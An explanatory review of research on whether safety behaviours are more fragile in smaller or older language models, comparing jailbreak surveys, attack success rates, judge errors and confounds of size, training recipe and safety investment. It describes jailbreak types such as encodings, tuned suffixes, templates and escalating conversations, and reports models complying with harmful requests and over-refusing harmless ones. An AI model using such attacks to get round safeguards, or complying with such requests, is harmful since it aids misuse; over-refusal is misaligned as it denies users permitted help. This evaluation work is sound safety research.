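# Are safety behaviours more fragile in smaller or older language models, and why?

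## Safety behaviours and three explanations for their fragility

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities computed from the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model fluency and knowledge but is not meant to teach it which requests to decline. Further training teaches it safety behaviours, such as declining harmful requests, avoiding hateful language and following instructions. The more easily these behaviours fail, either on plain requests or under pressure, the more fragile they are.

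Researchers disagree about whether small models are more fragile than large ones, and *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) collects some of the conflicting results. One benchmark covered model families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and found no link between size and robustness within a family. In another family, a 1.6-billion-parameter model was about four times easier to attack with plain harmful requests than the 12-billion-parameter model. Among models distilled from DeepSeek's (trained on a larger model's outputs), one type of attack succeeded more often as size rose, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. The results conflict partly because researchers measure different things and call them all safety.

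### Refusal, toxicity avoidance and instruction adherence

Refusal means declining to help with a harmful request. Suppose a user asks a model for a text message that pretends to be from a neighbour's bank and asks for her password. Refusal fails if the model writes a message the user could send, rather than declining and perhaps explaining how to recognise such messages.

Toxicity avoidance keeps demeaning or hateful text about people out of a model's replies. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 models with downloadable weights, compares two models' replies to a prompt asking for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them. Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to promote the idea, while DeepSeek-R1-7B opened with "Certainly!" and set out the benefits under headings. Llama avoided the toxic text by refusing, so toxicity avoidance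 overlaps with refusal. They are still distinct, because a model can also use toxic language when answering an innocent question that it has no reason to refuse.

Instruction adherence means following, within limits, the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model and of the person using it. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) has them follow both unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safe partial answer. Instructions can also conflict, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a framework for deciding which ones apply, called the Chain of Command. For example, a furniture shop might tell its assistant never to promise refunds, and a customer might then write that the manager has already approved one. An assistant that adheres to its instructions passes the customer to the staff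 instead of promising the refund.

### How developers train these behaviours

Training after pretraining usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers add much of the safety data at this stage. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this data as harmful queries paired with refusals.

Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's answers. Developers then train a reward model to predict those rankings, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, as the engineers' overview *Large Language Models*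 (2026) explains. The open recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Post-training does not have to include safety data at every stage. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same published post-training recipe, which introduces safety examples during SFT. They left out the original model's reinforcement-learning stages because those stages add no safety data. A later stage that rewards only helpfulness or correct arithmetic can weaken refusals learned earlier.

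A model's parameter count is separate from its training recipe, and the developer sets it when designing the model. A model with more parameters has more room for knowledge and skill but needs more memory. At 16 bits each, a billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as small up to about 5 billion parameters, which is roughly what a phone or laptop can run. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a much higher limit, with everything up to 31 billion in its smaller class.

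The other is vintage, meaning the model's release date and so the training methods available to its developer. As these methods change, so does what counts as a safe reply. Earlier refusal training taught models to either comply with a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes training that instead grades the output, penalising unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewarding whatever help the model can safely give. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5, which was trained this way, was more helpful than the earlier o3, and its remaining failures were less severe. Older models also face attacks that were published only after they were trained.

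### Direct requests, jailbreaks and misunderstanding

A direct request states its harmful aim plainly, while a jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in role-play or an encoding. Performance on one is a poor guide to performance on the other. Maple and colleagues sent eight models the same 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside known types of attack. The share of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell slightly for sexual content, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues point out that the hazards models refuse most reliably in plain form also have the most refusal behaviour to bypass. If a model already complies with most direct requests, a small rise under attack is not evidence that it is robust, because it had few refusals to bypass.

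A model can also look safe because it did not understand the request. If an attack hides its aim in a cipher, a model that cannot read the cipher produces something irrelevant and harmless. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold below which the model misreads such prompts and above which the attack works unless safety training covered that disguise. This matters for small models, some of which, as Wang and colleagues found, resist complicated attacks mainly by failing to follow them. One way to check is to put a harmless request in the same disguise. A model that answers it properly and declines the harmful version has shown some actual refusal.

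The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model is judged to have carried out:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{replies judged harmful}}{\text{replies evaluated}}$$

Researchers disagree about which replies count as successful attacks. Some count any reply that does not refuse, some require a real attempt at the task, and some require a reply that achieves the harmful aim. The same replies can therefore produce three quite different attack success rates (ASRs), and the judge (the person or model that labels the replies) can also make mistakes. ASRs from different studies are not directly comparable, and most useful comparisons are between models within a single study.

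A low ASR is also easy to obtain, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Evaluations therefore need a second measure, over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. For example, Llama-3-8B declined to help a user set up a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to the training examples. Harmful queries also contain plenty of innocent wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to that wording too.

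ASR does not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), two training methods brought a model to similar ASRs on harmful requests but very different refusal rates on harmless ones. The harmless set contained 1,000 toxic-looking prompts, chosen because widely used models tend to refuse them. The model refused 53% of these before the training, and 66% or 99% after it, depending on the method. A high refusal rate does not guarantee safety either. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless prompts but complied with 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures.

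### Capability, recipe and investment

If small or old models do fail more often, one explanation is that they are less capable. Recognising that a request is harmful takes some grasp of what it would lead to, and a weak model may catch only the obvious phrasing. Older models also tend to be less capable than newer ones of equal size. If capability is the cause, failures on direct requests should fall as size rises, provided that the training recipe stays fixed. The prediction is less clear for jailbreaks, since a larger model may be able to follow an attack that a smaller one cannot, and so fail more often. An attack success rate that rises with size under elaborate attacks is therefore compatible with capability mattering a great deal. If the failure rate on direct requests stayed the same across sizes, with the recipe truly fixed, that would be much harder to reconcile with this explanation.

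The second candidate explanation is the training recipe, meaning the data, stages and methods that produced the model. If it is right, size should matter little, and models of equal size should differ, even two checkpoints (saved versions) descended from one base model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often two branches of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. Both branches had 7 billion parameters and came from the same base model, whose rate was 39.0%. After SFT, the rate was 3.0% in the branch for ordinary instructions and 8.9% in the branch for step-by-step reasoning. DPO then raised the rate in both. Parameter count stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain these changes.

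Parts of the training recipe that come before safety training may also affect safety behaviours. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took two copies of one checkpoint and finished pretraining one on ordinary web pages and the other on safety-related material. After identical SFT and DPO, the two models refused at different rates.

Chance complicates this prediction. Chang and colleagues applied their safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from an earlier project, DataDecide, which had pretrained three models on each of 25 corpora. The three models for each corpus differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The corpus accounted for about 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the particular pretraining run for another 32%, and the order of examples in post-training for the remaining 19%. These estimates have wide margins of error, but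 even at the low end, two models of the same size and recipe can differ noticeably, so a difference between a single pair of models is weak evidence.

The third explanation is investment, meaning the effort a developer puts into safety data, red-teaming (paying people to attack the model before others do), fixing the problems they find, and outer safeguards such as separate programs that screen replies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes differences in robustness among the most advanced systems mostly to the resources that companies put into building and testing defences. If this is right, robustness should vary by developer and by category of harm, and be greater where developers have put in more effort.

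The prediction about categories is especially useful because it can hold within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Size and release date can't explain this gap within one model. The most likely reason is that more effort went into the biological safeguards, though the Institute also says that some categories may be easier to defend because they have fewer legitimate uses to protect.

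### Why released models blur the three causes

A hypothetical developer offers two language models, one large and one small. The large one was released this spring. The small one was released the year before, was trained on a smaller set of safety examples, and had its weights rounded to lower precision to fit on a phone. Red-teamers spent six weeks on the large model and two days on the small one. When an outside tester sends both models the same 200 harmful requests, the small model complies with 60 and the large one with 10.

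The tester can truthfully report that the small model is more fragile, but has learned almost nothing about why, because size, age, compression and testing all changed together. Statisticians call this confounding. Separating the effects would mean training a new small model with the large one's data and methods, leaving it uncompressed, and running the test again. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even within one family, public small models often differ in undisclosed details of architecture, pretraining data and safety training.

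Investment and recipe are even harder to separate, because much of the money is spent on the recipe, as when red-teamers find a weakness and the developer writes new training examples to cover it. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance stayed fairly stable within model families across sizes and generations, and concluded that training objectives matter more than scale. That may well be true, but models in a family also share a developer, with its budget and priorities, and the result would look the same if those were the cause.

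The effects of the training recipe can sometimes be separated from those of the effort spent on safety. Safeguards outside the model take effort to build but don't change its weights, so if a difference between models disappears when testers switch those safeguards off, the training recipe didn't cause it. A published recipe allows the opposite test, because a small laboratory can use it without repeating the months of effort a large team spent developing it.

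## Surveys of many small models

Most of the evidence on small models comes from surveys, in which researchers download many released models, send them all the same harmful requests and compare the attack success rates. Because the models differ in size, training recipe and developer all at once, a survey can show how often small models fail but gives much weaker evidence about why.

### The largest survey

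The largest survey is by Wang and colleagues, and the ACM CCS security conference published its revised version in November 2026. It covers 59 models from 15 families, released between April 2023 and April 2025, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers included only models trained to follow instructions, with weights anyone can download. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories. The categories come from AI providers' usage policies, so they include legal, financial and health advice as well as fraud and malware.

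The model received each question as a direct request and through 11 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks included strings of odd text that an algorithm tunes to the target model, templates that people share online, attempts at persuasion, and a conversation that starts innocently and escalates over several turns. A classifier from an existing safety benchmark then labelled every reply as harmful or safe.

The average attack success rate was above 40% for 36 of the 59 models (61.0%), and 22 models (37.3%) complied with more than half of the direct requests.

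The failures clustered by model family. Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi models resisted most methods fairly well, while SmolLM, StableLM and TinyLlama models failed under nearly all of them. In the tables of the survey's first version, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 8.6% of direct requests and SmolLM-1.7B, which is almost the same size, with 71.4%. With 70 questions, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 12 percentage points either way, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the gap.

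The results for individual categories rest on much less data. With five questions each, their 95% confidence intervals are 26.5 percentage points wide on average. Average ASR still differed clearly between categories, from 17.5% for health advice to 60.9% for questions about government decisions, with malware at 40.9%. Some of the failures in the overall results therefore concern politics and advice, where a developer may never have meant the model to refuse. The ranking of the models does not seem to depend on this set of questions. Direct requests from five other benchmarks produced much the same pattern, and for crimes the models' rates correlated at 0.94 with those on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 questions.

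In the first version, from March 2025, Wang and colleagues named model size as one of four key factors behind vulnerability, along with architecture, training data and training techniques, but wrote elsewhere in the paper that size had little to do with it. Their evidence at that point was a set of comparisons between individual models, in which larger models were sometimes safer and sometimes less safe. For the revised version, they dropped the 7-billion-parameter models, added newer small ones and four more attacks, and calculated correlations across the whole collection, correcting for running 65 statistical tests. The share of models with an average ASR above 40% rose from 47.6% to 61.0% between the versions. The share failing more than half of direct requests barely changed (38.1% and 37.3%), so the added attacks are the most likely reason for the rise.

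### How capability can help and hurt

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.11 between model size and average ASR, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. This result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ASR was strongly correlated with general ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, but the direction of the correlation depended on the attack. The table gives a selection of their correlations with ASR, with an asterisk marking those that remain significant after the correction.

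| How the request arrived | Model size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | −0.21 | −0.71* |
| Machine-tuned suffixes (range over five attacks) | −0.27 to +0.16 | −0.65* to −0.14 |
| Templates rewritten by an algorithm | +0.44* | +0.36* |
| Template with an adaptive search | +0.50* | +0.55* |
| Escalating conversation | +0.41* | +0.54* |

More capable models failed far less often on direct requests but more often in the escalating conversation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a better grasp of language, which helps a model recognise obvious harm but also helps it follow an elaborate jailbreak through to a coherent answer. This matches what the capability explanation predicts.

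The results for machine-tuned suffixes also fit this account. Although these attacks are sophisticated, models with higher MMLU scores had lower ASRs against them, probably because the harmful request remains in plain view and the model can recognise it without decoding anything. Scores on IFEval, a test of whether models obey precise instructions, also support the account. They had no significant relationship with failures on direct requests (−0.12), but correlated at +0.50 with success for the template that uses an adaptive search. That second figure rests on fewer cases because many of the models have no published IFEval score.

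If weak models resist elaborate attacks by failing to follow them, their replies should often be irrelevant to the requests. Wang and colleagues measured how relevant the replies were, and the results supported this explanation. In the survey's first version, MobiLlama-0.5B complied with 52.9% of direct requests, but with only 2.3% of the same requests when they were placed inside human-written jailbreak templates. Safety training is unlikely to explain this gap, because it should make a model refuse more often when the harm is obvious. When the researchers read replies from similar families, such as Dolly and TinyLlama, they found models that complied with almost every plain request but lost track of it when an attack surrounded it with other text.

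Parameter count is a poor proxy for MMLU performance when the models come from different developers. MobileLLaMA-2.7B scored 27.3, where guessing gives about 25, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, at little more than half the size, scored 60.9. Size can therefore be almost unrelated to average attack success rate across these models, even though capability matters a good deal.

### Incompetence that looks like safety

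A low ASR in a small model can therefore reflect either safety or a lack of capability, and several surveys have run into this problem. Wang and colleagues translated their questions into six languages. Models that officially support only English generally had higher ASRs in Chinese and Italian than in Bengali and Swahili, probably because they had learned some of the more common languages during pretraining and could do little with the rarer ones. Wang and colleagues call this a capability deficit and warn against interpreting it as robust safety.

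Yi, Cong and colleagues had found something similar in a smaller survey, *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (Findings of the ACL, 2025). They tested 13 models of up to 4 billion parameters and three of 7 or 8 billion, first with direct requests from five datasets and then with five types of jailbreak. TinyLlama-1.1B had the worst result on direct requests, complying with 63.8% of them. When an attack hid the harmful word in a picture made of text characters, the attack success rate for TinyLlama was only 8.9%. Its replies were meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the judge had classified as harmless.

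A different scoring method could have produced the opposite error. Yi and colleagues had first considered keyword scoring, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no standard refusal phrase. Nonsense contains no such phrase, so the small models' ASRs came out too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks in rarely used languages had a mean ASR of 96.0% with keyword matching but 2.7% with a language model as judge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes examples of incoherent text that received unreliable safety verdicts from model judges too.

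Surveys can avoid mistaking misunderstanding for safety by giving it a separate label. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, sorted 10,500 replies from five models into harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and a small remainder that fitted none of these. Harmful replies fell from 22.87% for plain-text requests to 0.13% for encoded ones, which a conventional survey would have reported as near-perfect safety. But 65.60% of the replies to encoded requests were comprehension failures. For example, Mistral 7B responded to an encoded request for ransomware by claiming to have decoded the message and reciting the opening lines of *Hamlet*.

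Mistral 7B had the highest rate of comprehension failure of the five models, at 40.38% across all forms of prompt, so the rate did not fall steadily with size. But Llama 3.2 3B misunderstood more often than Llama 3.1 8B, in 28.10% of replies compared with 14.24%. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma model also had a higher rate than its 9-billion-parameter one, at 17.19% compared with 2.90%, although the two belong to different generations. Maddula notes that the judge assigned this label more readily than a human checker did, so the rates may be somewhat high. The study also had no harmless encoded prompts for comparison.

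*Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that operate software tools, pairs harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. One pair consists of paying a bribe and paying an authorised invoice. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Haiku 4.5 made any harmful calls in these pairs. But Gemini completed all 110 harmless tasks and Haiku only 61, so Haiku's lack of harmful calls is weaker evidence of good judgement. None of the surveys of small models described here includes a harmless counterpart for every attack.

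Empty replies can mislead in the same way. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on 94 prompts designed to override a model's instructions. It included two sizes of four model families, and in each family the smaller model failed on 31% to 71% of the prompts while the larger one never failed. Taken at face value, this is the clearest effect of size in any of these surveys.

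The scoring makes this result hard to trust. Jaiswal and colleagues counted an empty reply as safe, and two other models with perfect scores, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, frequently returned nothing. They suggest that a safety mechanism blocked the output before the model began to write. That seems doubtful for Mistral 7B, which gave harmful replies to 91.00% of Maddula's plain requests. In a second experiment with 73 jailbreaks, the size effect reversed for one family, with 36 failures from Llama 3.2 3B and seven from the 1B model. Qwen3-4B completed no replies in that experiment, so its zero failures are not evidence about its safety. Jaiswal and colleagues do treat empty replies as a separate kind of failure, and they conclude that size alone doesn't explain safety, although the failure rates from their first experiment give a very different impression when read alone.

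### Does size hardly matter?

Wang and colleagues' average correlation of +0.11 does not prove that size is irrelevant. The average combines opposing relationships that partly cancel out. Larger models did somewhat better on direct requests but clearly worse against three of the jailbreaks, so a different mix of attacks would have produced a different average. The correlation for direct requests is also imprecise. With 59 models, an observed value of −0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4, which would be a substantial effect, to zero.

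Incompetence also pushes up the correlation between model size and attack success rate (ASR). If the weakest models get low ASRs because they can't follow the attack, and many are also among the smallest, small models will look safer than they are. Removing replies that showed no understanding would make the comparison fairer but leave few replies from the models of most interest.

The survey also stops at 5 billion parameters, and a correlation measured over a narrow range can miss a difference that appears in larger models. Wang and colleagues' results for the StableLM family illustrate this. Two versions with 1.6 billion parameters complied with 53 and 43 of 70 direct requests (75.7% and 61.4%), while a 12-billion-parameter version complied with 13 (18.6%). The two small versions differed considerably despite being the same size, but even the better one failed more than three times as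 often as the large one. This is only one family, and models that share a name may not have been trained the same way, but it is enough to show that a flat trend among small models shouldn't be extended to large ones.

Yi and colleagues overstate their findings in the other direction. They write that security tends to fall as models get smaller, and that it falls more under jailbreaks than on direct requests. The three larger models did have a slightly lower average attack success rate (ASR) under jailbreaks, about 25% against 31% for the 13 small ones. But among the small models, the rank correlation between size and average jailbreak ASR was only about +0.1, close to what Wang and colleagues found. In the Qwen2.5 family, jailbreak ASR rose with size, from 34.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 41.9% at 1.5 billion and 50.4% at 3 billion.

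Their results on direct requests are more encouraging for small models. Most of the well-known families failed on around 10% or less. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 2.0% and Qwen2.5-3B with 0.8%, compared with 5.9% for the much larger Llama 3 8B. So a model with a billion parameters can learn to refuse nearly all the plainly harmful requests in a standard test. But Llama 3.2 1B complied with 21.4% of the direct requests in the first version of Wang and colleagues' survey, which used different questions and a different judge. Some of the difference may come from that survey's requests for legal or financial advice.

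In a more recent survey, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first posted in October, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with 250 prompts each. The correlation between size and ASR was −0.64 (p = 0.12), meaning that if size made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up about 12% of the time. They conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness, which is correct as a statement about statistical significance. But −0.64 is a large correlation, and with only seven models it would have had to reach about −0.79 to pass the usual threshold. The result is compatible with both a strong effect of size and no effect.

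The seven models also rank differently depending on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest attack success rate under a keyword judge (40.8%) and the second lowest when a language model judged the content (18.4%). Part of the reason is that the keyword list contained only straight apostrophes, so at least 80 refusals with curly ones counted as successful attacks. The content judge, Phi-4-14B, is itself one of the seven models under test, and nobody has yet validated its labels against human ones. It also counted partly harmful replies as failures, and these make up most of the failures it recorded. It rated only 2.6% of all replies fully harmful.

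### Why surveys say little about cause

The strongest correlation in any of these surveys is the −0.71 that Wang and colleagues found between MMLU scores and failures on direct requests. It fits the view that capable models recognise harm better, but it fits the other two explanations almost as well. A developer whose 1.5-billion-parameter model scores 60 on MMLU has good data, skilled staff and plenty of computing power, and is likely to have spent more on safety training too. The amount of pretraining text also correlated with failures on direct requests, at −0.49, but a developer that can afford to train on trillions of words can usually afford red-teamers as well.

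To separate these possibilities, a survey would need a reasonable number of capable models from developers that neglected safety and of weak models from developers that took it seriously. Released models seldom fit either description. It is also hard to adjust for safety effort statistically, because few developers publish how much safety data they used and none of the surveys measures that effort.

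The number of models also overstates how much independent evidence there is. Seven of Wang and colleagues' 59 models are successive chat versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, and several other families contribute three or more. Models from one family share data, code and people, so they tend to succeed and fail together. The correction for 65 tests does not account for this. If the independent units are really the 15 families, the margins of error are considerably wider than they would be for 59 independent models.

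Models of nearly equal size from different families can differ widely, which suggests that recipe or investment matters but doesn't show which. Al Hasan and Biswas argued from the stability of families that training objectives outweigh scale. In their formal test comparing the Llama and Qwen families, however, the differences fell short of significance for both over-refusal (p = 0.07) and harmful compliance (p = 0.14), because each family supplied only a few generations. Wang and colleagues also made closer comparisons within their collection, for example between models with and without preference training, which bear on cause more directly than the overall correlations do. Comparing one developer's smaller and larger models also helps somewhat, since the developer's resources and general approach to safety are more likely to be the same.

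## Comparisons of sizes within a model family

Developers usually release a model in several sizes under one name. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, comes in versions from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Because these versions share a developer and usually much of the training data, comparing them removes some of the confounding in surveys.

Models in the same family can still differ in more than size. Meta's Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters belong to version 3.2, which has no 70-billion-parameter model, so researchers often compare them with Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers may also run the models differently. A small model fits on one cheap graphics card, often with its weights quantized to 4 bits, while a large one usually runs on the servers of a hosting company, which may add filters. Decoding, the rule for picking each piece of text from the model's probabilities, can differ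 as well. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely piece, while sampling picks partly at random and sometimes produces a harmful answer where greedy decoding would produce a refusal.

Each sibling also comes from its own pretraining run, which introduces chance differences. Chang and colleagues measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts got past their 1-billion-parameter models. These rates correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. A test with only one or two templates can therefore rank siblings by chance.

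### A steep fall in the Llama and Qwen families

The strongest evidence that size matters within a family comes from *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, a June 2026 hackathon project by one independent researcher, Anidipta Pal. Pal tested twelve models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 direct requests, spread evenly over cybercrime, misinformation, fraud, harassment and topics related to weapons of mass destruction, and then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. A classifier judged the replies, and one person rechecked a tenth of them.

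The table gives the ASRs for the two families and for two models that broke the pattern. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreak templates | Rise in points | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 2.30 |
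| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 2.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 1.79 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 1.91 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 2.39 |

In both families, larger models failed less often on direct requests and under templates. The margin of error is at most 5 percentage points either way, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain the differences under templates.

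The way Pal ran the models is a bigger concern. Within each family, the two smaller models ran on the same kind of graphics card, at 4 bits and with the same sampling settings, so the falls between them (19.6 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama) can't be due to a change of host or settings. The larger falls, of 38.6 and 36.4 points, come at the step up to 70 billion parameters or more, where Pal also switched from local 4-bit copies to hosted models with the host's default settings and, for Llama, to another generation. Pal did not run any model both ways, which would have shown how much the switch to hosted models matters. The evidence for an effect of size is therefore better below 7 billion parameters than above.

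### Percentage points and odds

The templates raised the attack success rate of the smallest Qwen model by 59.0 percentage points and that of the largest by 10.8. Comparing these increases is misleading because the two models had different rates without the templates.

Pal compares odds instead. If a model complies with a share *p* of requests, its odds of complying are *p* divided by 1 − *p*. The effect of the templates is then the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, where *p*₁ is the ASR on direct requests and *p*₂ the ASR under templates:

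$$s = \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this gives:

$$s = \ln\frac{0.708}{0.292} - \ln\frac{0.118}{0.882} = 0.89 - (-2.01) = 2.90$$

And for Qwen2.5-72B:

$$s = \ln\frac{0.126}{0.874} - \ln\frac{0.018}{0.982} = -1.94 - (-4.00) = 2.06$$

A shift of 2.90 means that the templates multiplied the small model's odds of complying by about 18, compared with about 8 for the large model. The small model still did worse, but its multiple was a little over twice the large model's.

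Percentage points can exaggerate the difference between models. Suppose a template multiplies every model's odds of complying by ten. A model that starts at 12% ends at about 58%, a rise of 46 points, while one that starts at 2% ends at about 17%, a rise of 15 points. The first rise is three times as large, even though the template had the same effect on both models' odds. Dividing the final rate by the starting rate can understate the difference instead. The ASR of Qwen2.5-0.5B rose sixfold and that of Qwen2.5-72B sevenfold, partly because the smaller model started at 11.8%, and a rate that high can't grow more than about 8.5 times before it reaches 100%.

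The shifts ranged from 1.7 to 2.9 across all twelve models, averaging 2.33 for the six with up to 7 billion parameters and 2.00 for the six larger ones. The templates therefore weakened models of every size by a roughly similar factor, and much of the difference between small and large models already appeared on direct requests. This fits the capability explanation. The models ranked almost identically with and without the templates (rank correlation 0.96), so for this set of attacks, testing only direct requests would have identified the weak models but badly understated how often they fail under attack.

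Log-odds help show whether templates hurt small models disproportionately. Someone choosing a model for a product will care more about the raw rates, and 70.8% is far worse than 12.6% even if the shifts in log-odds are similar.

### When attack success rates are comparable

The judge's labelling mistakes may also explain the remaining gap of 0.33 between the average shifts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0 to 0.7 even without allowing for those mistakes.

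Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what it takes for two ASRs to be comparable. The rates must be estimates of the same quantity, and the judge must measure that quantity accurately for both models. Using the same judge is not enough, because it may make different mistakes on different models' replies. If a model's true ASR is α, the rate that a judge will report on average is:

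$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge labels harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful. Suppose two models both have a true ASR of 50%. On the first model's replies, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, which gives a measured ASR of 60%. On the second model's replies, it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. The second model therefore appears safer by 14 percentage points, although the judge's accuracy is 80% on both models.

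Pal applied the same reasoning in reverse to recover the true rates, assuming that the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. False alarms matter most when harmful replies are rare. The judge flagged 1.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's replies to direct requests as harmful, but under these assumptions more than half of those flags are false alarms and the true rate is about 0.9%. This lower starting point makes the effect of the templates larger, so the model's shift rises from 2.06 to 2.80, while the shift for Qwen2.5-0.5B rises less, from 2.90 to 3.27. After the correction, the small models average 2.59 and the large ones 2.56, and the gap falls from 0.33 to 0.03.

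Nobody measured the judge's error rates on these replies, so the corrected figures only show that a small amount of error could remove the gap in shifts. The gap in ASRs is much less sensitive to judge error. The same correction would put the two Qwen models at about 78% and 13% under templates, slightly further apart than before.

Automated judges also seem to be less reliable on small models. Agreement between the judge and the human checker (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Under templates, 31.1% of the 0.5B model's replies neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. As a stress test, Pal treated every unclear reply as a harmless one that the judge had wrongly counted as a success. The small models' average attack success rate, excluding the unusually robust Phi-3.5-mini, was still about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large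 models.

Judge error could decide the result when differences are smaller. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after correcting for false positives. A 10-point gap between two models in the same family is therefore weak evidence unless the judge's error rates are known for each model.

ASRs can also measure different quantities, most often because the number of attempts differs. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack counted as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the other was judged on a single reply. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts produce at least one success about 98% of the time. If the chance is 10%, the figure is nearly 100%, so a tenfold difference between two models in the same family would almost disappear.

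Attacks that keep searching until they succeed can hide an effect of size in the same way. The attack in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) succeeded every time on every model, so its ASR was the same for all of them. But in the Qwen2.5 family, it needed an average of 1.95 rounds of searching to break the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55.61 to break the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models in most of the other families also took more effort to break.

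### Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral

Phi-3.5-mini has only 3.8 billion parameters, but it complied with just 25.4% of the requests in templates, less than half the rate of Llama-3.2-3B. It also did much better than Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly twice its size. Wang and colleagues also found Phi models among the more robust small ones, so good training may make up for a lack of size. But Phi was the only local model to use greedy decoding by default, which could account for some of its lead.

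In the stress test for unclear replies, Phi's rate falls to 16.2%, about level with Llama-3.1-70B, while that of Llama-3.2-3B, the nearest model in size, falls only to 36.4%. By these published figures, Phi stays 20 points ahead of Llama-3.2-3B, although Pal writes that the lead does not survive the test.

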